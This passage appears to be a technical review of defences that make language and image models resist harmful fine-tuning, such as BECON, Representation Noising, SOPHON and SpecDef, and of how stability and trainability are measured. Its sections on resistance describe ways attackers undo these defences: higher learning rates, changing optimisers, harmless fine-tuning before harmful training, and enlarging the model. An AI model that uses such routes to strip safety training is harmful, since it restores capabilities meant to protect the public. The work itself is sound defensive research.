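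The method trains θ with a loss that has three terms. One raises κ for the harmful data, one lowers κ for the pre-training data, and one preserves performance on the pre-training task. Each of the first two provably moves κ in the right direction when used alone with small enough steps. This guarantee does not extend to the combination, so the balance between the terms depends on settings the defender chooses.

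### The relative immunization ratio

To evaluate the method, Zheng and colleagues introduced the relative immunization ratio, or RIR:

RIR = (κ_harmful after / κ_harmful before) / (κ_pre-training after / κ_pre-training before)

In the two-component example, the RIR is (16/4) / (1/4) = 16. An RIR near 1 means immunisation changed both tasks by about the same factor. A successful method should score far above 1.

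The first experiment used a public dataset of house sales. The pre-training task was predicting plot size, and the stand-in for the harmful task was predicting sale price. The table shows how many times larger each κ became, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Harmful κ | Pre-training κ | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising harmful κ only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Minimising the difference between the two κ values directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
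| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

Raising only the harmful κ slowed both tasks almost equally, so this defence did not preserve trainability. The third row shows a weakness in the RIR. The harmful task became only about 1.5 times as ill-conditioned, but the RIR is still 92.6 because the pre-training task became so much easier. The RIR alone would greatly overstate the resistance, so the two parts of the ratio are worth reporting separately.

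The method also worked on all 90 ordered pairs of tasks in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, with an average RIR of 70. IMMA succeeded on only one pair. The researchers then went beyond the theory by testing ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer. Both image classifiers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used two tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones, recognising car models and identifying the country where someone took a photograph.

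| Network and stand-in task | Harmful κ | Pre-training κ | RIR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

The number of steps in the convergence formula is roughly proportional to κ, so an attacker who wants ResNet18 to recognise cars needs about 2.4 times as many steps. Immunisation also lowers the model's ImageNet accuracy by nearly six points. The ViT results are much better on both measures.

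These results don't quite test trainability. The study's definition of an immunised model requires that other tasks become no harder to learn, but the only other task the study considers is the pre-training task. A low κ on ImageNet means someone could quickly retrain the final layer on photographs the network already classifies well. Few users need that, and the result doesn't show how fast the network would learn to recognise, say, plant diseases.

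The slowdown also depends on the attacker's method. In the linear case, an attacker could bring κ back to 1 by rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction. Some optimisers do this roughly and automatically, which may partly explain why CondNum, the version of this approach that Li and colleagues tested, lost most of its protection on one dataset when they changed the optimiser.

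### Why a large κ is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues object that the convergence formula gives only an upper limit on how far the weights remain from their best values. A large κ makes this limit fall slowly, but the weights can approach them much faster.

In the valley example, if the starting weights are already right along the valley and wrong only across it, one step at a learning rate of 1/100 reaches the minimum, however large κ is. Even in the worst case, the squared error along the valley falls to a hundredth of its starting value in about half the steps the formula allows, or roughly 2,300 at κ = 1,000. Resistance depends on whether harmful training has to move the weights far in the flat directions, and κ alone doesn't determine that.

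A defender therefore needs a lower limit on how much harmful loss remains. For κ above 2 and all but very small learning rates, Nguyen and colleagues derive one that has this form:

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3*t*) × initial loss − a weighted sum of squared gradients

Both losses are measured from the lowest value that training could reach. A large κ keeps the first part high. The second part grows with the learning rate and the gradients during the attack. If these are large, the limit falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The defender should therefore also make the harmful gradients small around the released model, so that each step of harmful training achieves little.

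The paper shows that a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the harmful behaviour. Gradients vanish at a minimum, but when some directions are very flat, they can also be small while the loss is well above its minimum. The remaining loss can be as large as the squared gradient divided by 2σ_min. If the squared gradient is 0.02, the remaining loss is at most 0.01 when σ_min is 1, but can be as much as 1 when σ_min is 0.01.

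The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who calculates each gradient from the whole dataset. Language models have far more complicated losses, and attackers use small batches. The sum also covers every step of the attack, but immunisation flattens the loss only around the released weights. An attacker can usually take larger steps where the loss is flat, and may find steep gradients outside that region.

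### How BECON puts this into practice

Nguyen and colleagues built a method called BECON on this analysis. It fine-tunes a language model with the following loss:

*L* = ℓ_align + λ₁ × ℓ_plateau + λ₂ × ℓ_min − λ₃ × ℓ_max

- ℓ_align is the ordinary loss on safe answers to harmful requests.
- ℓ_plateau measures how much the harmful loss would fall after one small step of harmful training. For a short step, this is approximately the step length times the size of the gradient. The method gives more weight to the harmful examples that the step affects most.
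- ℓ_min and ℓ_max are substitutes for the smallest and largest curvature, which are too expensive to calculate for a large model. BECON divides each harmful batch into groups of four examples, calculates a gradient for each group, and takes the smallest and largest squared gradient. Training lowers the first and raises the second.

The plateau term shrinks harmful gradients while the last term increases the largest group gradient, so the two partly work against each other. The chosen weights favour the plateau term, with λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1. The researchers checked the effect on κ itself only for a single added matrix in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where σ_min fell and σ_max rose as intended.

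No term in this loss rewards general knowledge or the ability to learn something new. If a model immunised with BECON is still trainable, it is because the changes aimed at harmful data happened not to impair training on other data.

### BECON's resistance

For the open-weight test, Nguyen and colleagues immunised Llama-2-7B and attacked it with LoRA on harmful examples from BeaverTails. They noticed that earlier papers' immunisation, attack and test sets overlapped, so they made three separate ones. The harm score here is the percentage of answers to 699 test questions that a classifier judged harmful. First they varied the number of epochs:

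| Method | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Representation Noising | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

Then they varied the learning rate:

| Method | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
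| TAR | 28.5 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| Representation Noising | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Booster | 1.0 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| BECON | 1.1 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 54.5 |

BECON almost completely resisted the weaker attacks, but raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the harm score from 1% to 34%. Under the strongest attacks, every method ended at about the same level. The BECON paper acknowledges that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

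The sweeps don't include an undefended model, so the lowest scores may be partly due to weak attacks. The same problem affects a test in which the attacker trained all the weights. BECON's harm score stayed below 6% in that test, but the attack used only 100 harmful examples.

Booster's scores are a further reason for caution. Its central term is very similar to BECON's plateau term, but it has no term for κ. Booster had a lower harm score than BECON at five of the six training lengths, and BECON had a lower one at five of the six learning rates, usually by small margins. BECON's terms for κ seem to have added very little in this setting.

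Most of these figures come from one seed. The researchers reran both methods with two more seeds at the two settings where Representation Noising had beaten BECON by the widest margins. At 20 epochs, Representation Noising scored 16%, 44% and 37%, compared with 27%, 25% and 25% for BECON. Representation Noising's win with the first seed was largely luck, and BECON is more consistent.

BECON did better in a fine-tuning service setting, where 200 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. It had the lowest harm score in eight of nine pairings of a model with a harmless task. With Llama-2-7B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 23.94% after ordinary safety training. Adding only the κ terms lowered it to 20.13%, adding only the plateau term lowered it to 10.40%, and the full method lowered it to 3.72%. On two other tasks, the κ terms alone achieved nearly all of the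 full method's reduction, so how much they help varies considerably with the customer's task.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the same setting with harmful examples from a different source, PureBad-100, which made up a tenth of the data. The harm scores were between 2% and 3% with BECON and between 11% and 16% with ordinary safety training. BECON therefore did better on unfamiliar data than Representation Noising did with HEx-PHI, although the attack was weaker and used mostly harmless data.

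They also adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B, where it gave slightly higher harm scores than ordinary safety training on all three tasks. Zheng and colleagues might have found better settings, but the result fits the argument that raising κ is not enough.

The last test of resistance was on unlearning. A model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO alone answered 63% of questions correctly after relearning from 60 examples. With BECON's terms added to NPO, the model answered 36% correctly, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

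### What BECON costs harmless users

Nguyen and colleagues compared the immunised model with one that had not been immunised, before and after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks. These included SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and AG News, which involves sorting news articles into four categories.

| Property | Test | Not immunised | BECON | Change in points |
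|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | MMLU | 45.66% | 45.14% | −0.52 |
| Stability | TruthfulQA | 38.94% | 42.54% | +3.60 |
| Stability | ARC | 76.30% | 71.74% | −4.56 |
| Stability | HellaSwag | 58.96% | 55.26% | −3.70 |
| Trainability | SST-2 | 93.90% | 93.50% | −0.40 |
| Trainability | AG News | 84.10% | 88.47% | +4.37 |
| Trainability | GSM8K | 18.17% | 15.97% | −2.20 |

The drops in ARC and HellaSwag scores are larger than any that Representation Noising caused on standard benchmarks. The rise in the TruthfulQA score doesn't make up for them, because TruthfulQA is a poor measure of general ability.

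Trainability looks better, but two of the three tasks are poor tests of it. A language model can often classify reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task) without fine-tuning, and it may already be able to sort news articles. The comparison doesn't include accuracy before training, so it doesn't show how much the models learned and how much they could already do. Both models could have reached their near-identical SST-2 scores while learning very little.

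The rise of more than four points on AG News is probably too large to be chance, but it may not be a general benefit of immunisation. In the fine-tuning-service setting on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, BECON reached 82.13% on AG News, compared with 83.20% for ordinary safety training.

GSM8K is the hardest of the three tasks and the only one on which the immunised model clearly did worse. It scored 2.2 points lower, a drop of about 12% relative to the other model's score. However, with 1,000 test questions, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.7 points if we ignore that both models answered the same questions, so a single run could produce a gap this large by chance.

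Another experiment in the paper makes this result look more favourable. Llama-2-7B with ordinary safety training scored 12.23% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the same kind of harmless data, compared with 15.97% for BECON. The 18.17% therefore seems to come from a model without safety training. If so, ordinary safety training reduced trainability more than BECON did, and a defender already planning safety training would lose nothing on this task by choosing BECON instead. Whether BECON appears to reduce trainability depends on the base model it is compared with.

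As with Representation Noising, the evidence covers only final scores. The paper's standard training run for these tasks is 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, or 1,250 steps at a batch size of 16. A model that learned at half the normal speed might well have caught up by then. It is odd that the paper never reports how quickly the immunised model learns a harmless task, since the theory behind BECON is entirely about the speed of learning.

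### Whether resistance survives harmless fine-tuning

If an immunised model remains trainable, people will train it, and their training will change the weights its resistance depends on. To test whether the resistance survives, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each GEM dataset, then attacked them with 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The first row repeats the result of the same attack without prior harmless training.

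| Harmless training first | Base, before attack | Base, after attack | Immunised, before attack | Immunised, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ViGGO | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E2E NLG | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| DART | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CACAPO | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Conversational Weather | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Harmless training made the base model easier to attack in all five cases. The immunised model resisted attacks well in four, but after training on CACAPO its harm score reached 0.27, more than three times the score without harmless training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that further harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence.

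The paper concludes that harmless training by itself made neither model more harmful, but the immunised model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.16 after E2E NLG. The scores of 0.00 also need checking, because a model that has just learned to turn every sentence into a data record might answer a harmful question with a meaningless record, which the classifier would rate as harmless. The attack was also the weakest of the six in the main comparison, so these results can't show whether the model would still withstand the stronger ones.

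The evidence for BECON covers only the safety of the fine-tuned model, not its resistance to a later attack. After training on GSM8K with no harmful examples, the BECON model's harm score rose from 0.67% to 1.86%. With ordinary safety training, it rose by almost the same amount, from 0.81% to 2.05%, so there was little damage for immunisation to prevent. When Nguyen and colleagues included harmful examples, they mixed them with the harmless ones rather than training on them afterwards.

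The order of harmless and harmful training matters because an attacker can choose it. Someone who fails to train an immunised model on harmful data could train it on a large harmless dataset, which should work if the model meets the trainability condition, and then retry the harmful training from the new weights. Li and colleagues found that changing an image generator's starting weights, even without changing its output, removed more than half of the average protection. Harmless fine-tuning also changes the starting weights, and it requires no knowledge of the defence.

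The same thing can happen without an attacker planning it. A company might download an immunised model, fine-tune it for customer support and publish the result. Anyone who later downloads that version gets whatever resistance is left, and they can't learn how much that is from the original developer's tests.

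## Why some studies treat stability and trainability as one property

When Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON for open weights, they measured general accuracy before fine-tuning and task accuracy after it, and treated these as measures of separate properties. In their experiments on fine-tuning services, they measured usefulness only by accuracy on the customer's task after fine-tuning, and took this as evidence of trainability. In their survey, Huang and colleagues call the same measurement fine-tune accuracy and use it to test stability.

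Treating stability and trainability as one property makes sense if everyone fine-tunes a model before using it. But many people who download open weights never fine-tune them, and for these users a single score can hide a serious loss of stability.

### A single measure for fine-tuning services

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses "stability" to describe the model before anyone trains it further. Huang and colleagues use the same word for performance after fine-tuning. They require a model fine-tuned with the defence in place to reach "the same or similar level of performance on the user downstream task" as one fine-tuned without it.

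These studies treat stability and trainability as one property because they focus on fine-tuning services, where the customer uses only the finished model. The provider wants the model to learn enough "for performing the user's benign downstream task" while remaining safe. If the finished model works well, the customer has no reason to care whether immunisation weakened the model the provider started from.

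The survey probably also treats stability and trainability as one property because it covers defences that providers apply before, during or after fine-tuning. A defence that repairs a model after fine-tuning doesn't change the model as it was before, so it would automatically pass the original stability test. Measuring every defence after fine-tuning and any repair makes the comparison fair.

Papers on individual methods make similar claims. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method makes fine-tuned models less harmful "while maintaining the performance of downstream tasks". *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains a model to keep its internal representations steady under small disturbances, and claims that the model keeps its reasoning ability on benign prompts. This last claim could describe either stability or trainability.

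The survey's list of benchmarks further mixes stability with trainability. It places MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC under fine-tune accuracy, alongside GSM8K and SST-2. Rosati and colleagues used the first three before any fine-tuning, to test the stability of Representation Noising. A benchmark can test either property, depending on when researchers use it.

Fine-tune accuracy does combine the two in a sense, because for any one task:

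accuracy after fine-tuning = accuracy before fine-tuning + gain from fine-tuning

Suppose one model starts at 0.70 and gains 0.12, and another starts at 0.40 and gains 0.42. Both finish at 0.82, so a customer who receives only the finished model can treat them as equal. Someone who wants to run the model as released would much prefer the first.

### When the original task stands in for all harmless tasks

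Research on image models sometimes narrows harmless use in a different way. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, set out to make a model "non-fine-tunable" for tasks chosen by the defender. Their method alternates between two kinds of training. One simulates an attacker's fine-tuning for 50 rounds and changes the starting weights so that it fails. The other continues ordinary training on the model's original task. In simplified form, the method minimises:

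*L* = −(loss on the restricted task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (loss on the original task)

The setting μ controls the balance between them. Deng and colleagues call their version of stability "intactness". They describe it as performing as well as the original model on benign tasks, but their formula includes only the pre-training data. Their other two goals require poor performance on the restricted task, before and after fine-tuning. None of the three goals requires trainability, the model's continued ability to learn a new harmless task.

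The condition-number study by Zheng and colleagues keeps the requirements for performance and ease of learning separate, but applies both to the pre-training data because, they explain, "there is only one other task". That is true of their mathematical setting, but users of a released model will bring many other tasks.

In the earlier two-component example, doubling the first component made the harmful task harder to learn and the pre-training task easier. Suppose a user has a harmless dataset that varies with strength 3 in the first component and 1 in the second. The same doubling raises its κ from 3 to 12, so training on it could take about four times as many steps. Someone who tested only the pre-training task would still conclude that immunisation had made harmless learning easier.

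One of the losses in SOPHON could also block harmless tasks by design. Deng and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from learning to identify people's race from photographs of their faces. Their first loss uses the race labels, so it targets only that task and can leave others, such as identifying gender, intact. Their second loss ignores the labels and trains the model to give every class the same probability. They acknowledge that this suppresses every classification task on those photographs. A company could therefore fail to train the model to detect when drivers close their eyes, even if the model's accuracy on the original task was unchanged.

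How easily an immunised model learns its original task is useful evidence of trainability only if the new tasks resemble the original one. Testing a few unrelated tasks, including some that use data similar to the harmful data, would give much stronger evidence of whether the model can learn new tasks.

### Why a shared measure is not enough

Rosati and colleagues' formal conditions for Representation Noising use the same capability measure, such as ROUGE-1, for both stability and trainability. The two results can therefore be put on one scale, but stability is measured on the released model and trainability on the model after fine-tuning.

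The study reported the results separately. Averaging its MMLU accuracy of 0.45 with its ROUGE-1 score of 0.83 on ViGGO would give 0.64, a number with no clear meaning. Dividing each score by the base model's score first would help, but evaluators would still have to decide how much of one property is worth giving up for the other.

The argument that both properties matter because both affect harmless users has the same gap. Lost stability harms people who only run the model, and the loss of either property may harm people who train it. Better trainability doesn't make up for lost stability if someone only runs the model.

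### What a retain term can protect

A single retain term in the loss might seem to protect both stability and trainability. Rosati and colleagues say their retain term "ensures stability". No other term in their loss rewards learning harmless tasks, yet the immunised model learned several of them well.

A second-order approximation shows why this won't always happen. After one training step on a harmless task, the loss is roughly:

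ℓ − η‖*g*‖² + ½η²*g*ᵀ*Hg*

Here ℓ is the loss before the step, *g* is the gradient, and η and *H* are again the learning rate and the Hessian. The middle term is the improvement the gradient predicts, and the last term corrects for curvature.

Suppose the loss ℓ is 2, the squared gradient is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1. If a model's curvature in the direction of the gradient is 1, the step lowers its loss to 1.905. If another model's curvature is 100, the same step raises its loss to 2.4. The user could reduce η to 0.01 for the second model, but the step would then lower the loss by only 0.005. Both models start with the same loss, so they would look equally stable on this task.

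The usual retain term penalises only ℓ. It may help trainability indirectly by discouraging large changes to the model, but it doesn't control the gradient or the curvature. The results on language models fit this account. The 2024 demonstration and Representation Noising both used refusals as retain data and kept the released model stable, but only the model immunised with Representation Noising could still learn ViGGO. The methods differed in their other terms and in the amount of data, so the comparison can't identify the cause, but it shows that methods with similar retain terms can have opposite effects on trainability.

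A defender could protect trainability directly by simulating harmless fine-tuning during immunisation and rewarding the model for learning. This is the reverse of what SOPHON does for restricted tasks. The simulation would take more computing power, and the defender would still have to test tasks it did not include.

### SpecDef: unchanged outputs, blocked training

SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, shows most clearly that a model can be stable without being trainable. Rosati and colleagues designed it to leave the model's outputs unchanged while making the loss extremely steep in some directions.

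For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is the input. Multiplying *b* by 1,000 and dividing *a* by 1,000 leaves the output at 2*x* for every input. But if the loss is half the squared error and *x* is 1, the curvature with respect to *a* is *b*², which rises from 4 to 4,000,000. The largest stable learning rate for *a* is 2 divided by the curvature, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.0000005.

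At that rate, any other weight whose curvature is 1 loses only 0.00005% of its remaining error per step. Rounding can also erase changes this small. The extra steepness comes from the weights, so it affects training on a cookery book as well as training on instructions for a weapon.

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues did this to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The next table shows how the released model changed, with accuracy in percentage points:

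| Multiplier | Perplexity | MMLU | WinoGrande | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| 100,000 | −0.01 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | −0.02 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

By these measures, SpecDef is about as stable as a method can be. But when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers with a multiplier of 1 million, the model collapsed within about ten steps at all five learning rates. They acknowledge that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", including harmless data, and suggest that future versions might limit the effect to particular kinds of data.

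A smaller multiplier can instead speed up harmful training. With a multiplier of 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, harmful training took about 33 steps, compared with 293 for the unmodified model. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients can speed up learning as long as training doesn't diverge. Perplexity doubled in at least one of the three runs at these settings, so the faster training sometimes damaged the model. The stability results for multipliers of 1,000 and 100,000 are almost identical, so they don't reveal that one can speed up training while the other is meant to stop it.

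SpecDef can also cause problems that neither stability nor trainability covers. Applying it to every layer of a small model, SmolLM2-360M, increased its weights from 360 million to 876 million, so the model would need more memory to run. Rosati and colleagues tried quantisation as an attack and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. A harmless user who quantised the model to run it on a laptop could have the same problem, even if the original model had passed every stability test.

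The proof that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef by enlarging the model also covers other defences that work by slowing convergence.

### A worse model that still learns

The reverse can also happen. Deng and colleagues compared SOPHON with non-transferable learning (NTL), an older approach that lowers a model's accuracy on a chosen task but isn't designed to keep it low after fine-tuning. They started with an image classifier trained on ImageNette (ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet) and chose CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) as the restricted task.

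The table shows each released network's accuracy on its original task, then its accuracy on CIFAR-10 during fine-tuning. The researchers replaced each network's final layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the whole network.

| Network | ImageNette, as released | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 43.1% | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| NTL | 90.2% | 38.1% | 78.5% | 86.7% |
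| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

NTL lowered accuracy on the original task by more than nine points, but the network still learned CIFAR-10, the task NTL was meant to suppress, about as well and as quickly as the original network did. The gap between them after one epoch is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. NTL therefore failed to provide resistance, and the result also shows that a network can lose existing ability without becoming harder to train.

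SOPHON's network kept more of its original ImageNette accuracy than the other network, but it learned almost nothing about CIFAR-10. A researcher who looked only at ImageNette accuracy would have ranked it as the less damaged of the two, so accuracy on the original task is a poor guide to what a network can learn. SOPHON was meant to prevent the network from learning CIFAR-10, so this result doesn't show whether the network could still learn harmless tasks.

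In another example, replacing the original network's final layer with random weights should reduce its ImageNette accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. Yet after 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.1% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 84.8% when the researchers kept the original final layer. The earlier layers contained most of what was useful for the new task.

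A language model could also lose a skill and quickly regain it. Suppose immunisation leaves a model's knowledge intact but disrupts its ability to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Its zero-shot accuracy falls from 60% to 25%. A customer then trains the base and immunised models on 200 examples in this format, and both reach 62% after 40 steps. The immunised model passes the trainability test but fails the stability test, because without training its answers are no better than guesses. These numbers are invented, but the case is plausible because models commonly have trouble with one answer format.

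BECON comes closest to this pattern among the immunised language models. It lost accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag before fine-tuning, but afterwards it performed about as well as the non-immunised model on SST-2 and AG News. Because these are different tasks, the results don't show whether training would restore the lost accuracy.

### Four possible outcomes

The examples fill all four combinations of the two properties:

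| | Learns new tasks about as well as the base model | Learns new tasks much less well |
|---|---|---|
| **Works about as well as the base model when released** | Representation Noising, judged by final scores | SpecDef with a large multiplier; the 2024 demonstration |
| **Works much less well when released** | The NTL image network; the invented language model | A network with random weights |

To place a method in this table, an evaluation needs to test the model both at release and after fine-tuning. Tests at release can't distinguish the left column from the right, and tests after fine-tuning can't reliably distinguish the top row from the bottom, because a model that was weaker at release may have caught up by then.

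The placements also depend on which tests were run. Representation Noising might move to the right if someone measured its learning speed or tested it on tasks closer to the harmful data, and the 2024 demonstration is on the right because of a single task.

### When one score is enough

A combined score is adequate for a service that fine-tunes every model before anyone uses it, because accuracy after fine-tuning measures what the customer receives. If immunisation weakens the starting model but training fully repairs it, the customer is unaffected.

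Some services won't meet this condition. A provider may offer the immunised model both to customers who want to fine-tune it and to ordinary users, who need stability. A customer may also use the fine-tuned model for tasks that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. For example, a shop might train a chatbot on questions about deliveries and still expect it to understand a complaint or translate a message. In that case, the provider should test general ability after fine-tuning as well as accuracy on the customer's task.

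Final accuracy also does not measure the cost of training. Huang and colleagues chose 20 epochs for their experiments because this reduced the fine-tuning loss to almost zero. If an immunised model needs twice as many steps to learn the task, the customer may see no difference after a run this long, but the provider has to pay for the extra computing time. Even a provider with good reason to use one accuracy score should therefore report the number of steps needed to reach it.

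A good result from a service test can be misleading for open weights. Someone who saw only BECON's advantage over ordinary safety training on GSM8K might conclude that immunisation did not harm performance, and would miss the losses on ARC and HellaSwag before fine-tuning. The results differ partly because the comparison models differ, but someone who downloads BECON and never trains it still gets no benefit from the improvement on GSM8K.

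### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer plans to release a model with open weights and expects people to use it both as released and after training. The developer compares three immunisation methods, with the base model's performance set to 100, and decides in advance that an acceptable method must score at least 85 on each property. The numbers are invented:

| Method | Stability | Trainability | Average | Lower score |
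|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 76 | 88 | 76 |
| B | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| C | 70 | 120 | 95 | 70 |

Only B meets the requirement, but it has the lowest average. C has the highest average because its unusually good result after training offsets a 30% loss in the released model. Ranking the methods by the lower of their two scores puts B first and C last, the reverse of the ranking by average.

Scores could realistically exceed 100. BECON's accuracy on GSM8K was about 31% higher than that of the model with ordinary safety training, which would be a score of about 131 on this scale. Capping each score at 100 would prevent such a gain from offsetting a loss. The cap would lower C's average to 85, but A would still rank above B.

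A weighted average could be reasonable if the developer knew how people would use the model. If 90% ran it as released and 10% trained it, A would score 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 76 = 97.6 and B would score 87. The developer might then reasonably choose A and warn people that it is hard to train. If those shares were reversed, A would score 78.4 and B would still score 87. With open weights, the developer usually has to guess the shares, because download counts don't show how people use the model. Publishing both scores lets each user weight them to suit their own plans.
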